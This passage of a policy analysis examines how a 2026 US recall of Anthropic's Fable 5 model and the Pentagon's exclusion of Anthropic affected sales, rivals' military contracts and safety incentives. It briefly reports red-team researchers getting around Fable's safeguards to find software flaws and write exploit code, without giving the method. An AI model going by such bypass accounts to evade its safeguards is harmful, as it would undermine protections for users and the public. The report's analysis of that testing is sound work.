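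Sales grew quickly at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, Willison (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, a period that included the withdrawal. OpenAI's had grown 35% since the start of July, to more than $40 billion, and the newspaper linked that growth to GPT-5.6. OpenAI gained more from selling GPT-5.6 than from the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5.

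### Who used Fable when it came back?

On Vercel's gateway, Fable's daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the order, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had come back, but from different customers. The share of new teams doesn't show how many of the original teams left. If 100 teams used Fable in June, and all of them were among 1,000 teams using it in July, nine in ten of the July teams would be new even though none of the original teams had left.

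Hua's data show that after Fable returned, its share of early users' Claude-assisted pull requests was only about a third of what it had been in June. Some of the drop was probably because excitement about the new model had faded. Fable had also become less convenient, because a stricter safety filter now sent more ordinary programming requests to Opus 4.8.

Fable's price also held it back. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, businesses paid about $10 per million tokens for it, twice what they paid for GPT-5.6 Sol.

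| July 2026, Ramp's customers | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its developer's tokens | 6% | 25% |
| Share of spending on its developer's models | 11.4% | 23% |

Businesses spent about three-quarters as much on Fable as on Sol. The withdrawal may have contributed, because companies that had lost Fable once had reason not to depend on it. But Anthropic also offered a cheaper model, Opus 4.8, and businesses spent 3.5 times as much on it as on Fable in July, according to Ramp figures that Willison quotes. Fable did better in Vercel's figures, where it accounted for about a fifth of spending on Anthropic's models. The companies in Ramp's sample are slightly more technical than its usual ones, so Ramp thinks Fable was even less popular among businesses in general.

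### Did businesses lose confidence in Anthropic?

Ramp's adoption figures show no loss of customers at Anthropic. In June, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). By August, Anthropic had reached 43.8% and OpenAI 39.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. These figures don't show whether firms moved some of their work to OpenAI, but they make it unlikely that many left Anthropic altogether.

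The order may also have hurt American rivals by making customers wary of every American developer. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order caused panic in Europe about depending on American AI and delighted China's open-source developers. Wary customers had little reason to choose OpenAI over an open-weight model, because the government had also restricted OpenAI's new models.

Ramp has no direct count of firms that use open-weight models, but it tracks those that pay for platforms offering them. Their share of businesses that spend on AI rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, an average of about 0.26 points a month. By August it was 6.4%, an average of 0.3 points a month since June, so growth barely accelerated. In June, 93.2% of these firms also paid Anthropic, which suggests that they were adding suppliers rather than replacing Claude.

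But these are all American businesses, and the order was aimed at foreigners. European companies had more reason to worry about losing access again, and Ramp's data can't show whether they moved to open-weight models.

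## Does government action against one developer change what the others promise?

In 2026, the government punished two nearly opposite choices. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market because it judged the model's safeguards too weak. Together, these actions made it riskier for developers to restrict a model's use or to release a model.

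### What a rival could learn

The appeals court's September ruling gives any military supplier reason to worry about restricting how its products are used. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court held that the purchasing law does not require hostile intent. The judges counted against Anthropic both Claude's reported refusals of government requests and the company's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. On that reading, training a model to refuse some requests can count against its developer as much as a contract clause can.

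Judge Lin found in the California case that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. A rival could therefore conclude that it can keep its limits as long as it doesn't argue about them in the press.

The Fable order gives developers only limited reason to delay a release. Suppose two more weeks of work on safeguards would reduce the chance of an 18-day withdrawal from 20% to 5%. On average, the developer would save 2.7 days of sales (15% of 18) but lose 14. The delay would be worthwhile only if the developer expected a much longer ban or lasting damage to its reputation. Showing the model to officials while the developer is still testing it would delay the release far less, so developers are more likely to respond by giving the government earlier access.

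Anthropic's account of the order also suggests that safeguards give a developer little protection against a recall. The company says it doubled the number of people working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. If the government will recall a model over one narrow weakness despite that work, a rival gains less by spending more on its own safeguards.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

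OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. It published some of the clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stricter ones on 2 March, after widespread criticism.

| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic sought | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models |
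| OpenAI, 28 February | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| OpenAI, 2 March | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No change |

The first version of OpenAI's terms mostly promised that the Pentagon would follow existing law. Anthropic had objected to relying on existing law. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's revised terms cover purchased data, so they come much closer to what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National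 Security Agency, could not use its models without a new agreement.

On weapons, OpenAI relies more on technology than on the contract. It runs its models only in the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. It also operates its own safety filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. OpenAI considers these protections stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract.

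Critics doubt the contract's safeguards. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) notes that the new clauses forbid only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, whereas American agencies have long collected citizens' data incidentally while spying on foreigners. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told the outlet he did not believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. Neither critic is neutral, since The Intercept was suing OpenAI over copyright and Anthropic partly funds Carson's political group. But OpenAI could answer them by publishing the full contract, which it has not done.

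The contract is also weak on enforcement. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, replies that Anthropic also thought it was free to walk away. The appeals court has since made OpenAI's position more delicate by treating Anthropic's control over Claude's training and updates as a source of risk. OpenAI has some of the same control through its right to run and update its own filters.

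### Google and xAI gave up more

Google and xAI also agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that Google's contract states its AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That wording is closer to an expectation than a prohibition. Google can recommend restrictions, but the government does not have to follow them, according to Android Authority, which cites The Information.

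Google differs most from OpenAI in who controls the safeguards. Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. The text of xAI's contract is not public, so it may contain limits outsiders don't know about.

Google did not accept all military work, however. It left a Pentagon program to develop drone swarms, citing a lack of resources, although internal records showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware, which relays a Bloomberg report. A company that wanted to avoid Anthropic's fate might quietly decline a project instead of writing a limit into a contract. But companies also had reasons to be discreet about these decisions before the ban.

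### Why defend a competitor?

OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked it to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that an industry council whose members include OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple also objected, in a letter that did not name Anthropic.

Employees went further than their companies. Hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that nearly 900 employees of the two companies had also signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned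 over the company's agreement. Developers compete for these employees, so a company that opposes the ban may partly be trying to keep its staff.

Microsoft (2026) told the court in its own brief that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but gave contractors no such period, so Microsoft faced the cost of rebuilding those products immediately. Microsoft also agreed that nobody should use AI for mass domestic surveillance or let machines start a war on their own.

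Even a developer that cared only about competing could lose more from the precedent than it gained from the ban. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, while OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026. If the precedent made OpenAI six percentage points more likely to one day lose a tenth of a year's revenue in a similar dispute, the expected loss would be $210 million, more than the whole contract.

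Defending Anthropic also required little sacrifice, because a company could condemn the designation and still take the work, as OpenAI did. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. If many decided it was not, they could give up the customer and keep their safeguards. There was no general withdrawal in the first two months. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress.

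### What Anthropic promised for Fable's return

The Fable order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Those models all stayed on sale while Fable was withdrawn.

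To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained the stricter filter described earlier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also made four promises to the government:

- **Early access.** Officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a wide release, with help from Anthropic's staff. This applies to models that advance abilities relevant to national security.
- **Faster warnings.** Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious misuse and ways around its safeguards, and let them test its repairs.
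- **Joint research.** Anthropic will assign teams and computing power to the government's security research.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors on voluntary tests and security rules for all leading developers.

Anthropic said the promises combined existing work with new proposals, so the order did not produce all of them. The promises also set no minimum period for officials to test a model and include no commitment to wait for the officials' approval.

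Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on the part of the common standard that covers ways around safeguards. Their draft would score each method by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the method. A shared score could protect every developer from a recall over a trivial weakness, so competitors have a selfish reason to cooperate on it.

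### Did other developers change their releases?

Within two weeks of the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this preview as government-mandated, though other accounts say the government requested it.

Earlier government access to new models then became more routine. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, a senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

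For British testers, the policy could mean later access or none. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give them its Mythos 5.1 model, although they had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The policy adds a check if American tests come before the British ones, but if American tests replace them, a model may get no more scrutiny than before.

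The Fable order may not have caused these changes. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected organizations. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, and Anthropic says it had already spent weeks helping the government develop that approach. After July, the Hugging Face breach gave officials and developers another reason for caution.

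### Did selective action weaken the industry's promises?

In October, 17 former national security officials argued that government action against one developer would change what the others promise. They told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

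If they are right, rivals should have accepted weaker limits after the designation than they would have otherwise. Google's terms are the best evidence for this, since it signed about two months later and kept less control than OpenAI. But the Pentagon was already demanding such terms. It had insisted on "all lawful uses" in its talks with Anthropic since September 2025, and a January 2026 strategy memo reportedly told officials to buy models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military work, according to longform.social. Google might have signed the same contract to win the business even without the designation.

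OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is weak evidence that government action against one developer changes what the others promise. OpenAI settled the terms within hours of the designation, so of the government's actions against Anthropic, only the earlier threats could have influenced them. Three days later, OpenAI tightened its limits on surveillance, apparently more because of criticism from the public and its own staff than fear of the Pentagon.

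If the claim is right, companies should also become quieter about safety. Many people at rival companies spoke up instead, but mostly as individuals or through trade groups. If a company decided not to make a promise, or kept a criticism to itself, there would be no public record of it.

There is also no good evidence that the designation weakened promises about catastrophic risks. Limits on surveillance and weapons are separate from promises to test or delay dangerous models, and OpenAI made its training rules stricter later in the year. The government's behavior could explain the difference, because it punished limits on military use and rewarded stronger safeguards against hacking.

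Two cases can't settle the question. Both involved Anthropic, so any effect could depend on that company's reputation or its poor relations with the administration. Only a few rivals could respond, and their contracts are mostly secret. Better evidence would come from drafts of those contracts written before and after 27 February, or from comparing developers that wanted military work with similar ones that did not.

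### Would a power over every developer help?

A government that can block dangerous releases might relieve competitive pressure, because a developer that finishes its safety work would no longer lose customers to one that skips it. This depends on which developers the power covers. In the two examples from the first section, developers A and B each either hold back or cut safety. The table shows what happens if a government adds a penalty of 2.

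| Penalty | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both cut safety | Both hold back or both cut |
| On A alone, for cutting safety | A holds back, B cuts | Both hold back |
| On A alone, for holding back | Both cut | Both cut |
| On both, for cutting safety | Both hold back | Both hold back |

In the prisoner's dilemma, penalizing only A for cutting safety leaves A with a payoff of 1 and B with 4, whereas A would get 2 if both cut safety. In the coordination problem, the same penalty helps both developers because B can now trust A not to cut safety. If A is instead punished for its caution in the coordination problem, B expects A to cut safety and does the same. Only a penalty on both developers for cutting safety leads both to hold back whichever problem they face.

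The Fable order is most like the second row and the Pentagon's ban is most like the third, but neither matches exactly. The Pentagon punished limits on use, not safety testing, and the business at stake was too small to change a developer's whole strategy.

Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, even though it was the target of both actions. In its 12 June statement, it said the government should do this through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. After Fable's return, it asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* is more skeptical, warning that established companies could capture such a process and use it to keep others out, but it agrees that any intervention should at least be predictable.

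By autumn, the government was moving toward treating developers equally in its reviews, but the reviews were still unpredictable. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing leading models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers therefore could not show publicly that they had met its standard, and rivals could not check whether officials had applied it evenly.

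The power to block releases must also be credible. In both examples, a developer gains at most 1 by cutting safety, so a penalty of 2 is sure to deter it only if it thinks it has a more than even chance of being caught and punished. The federal center that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House had also asked the center's officials to report to it informally, which critics fear could politicize their findings. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.
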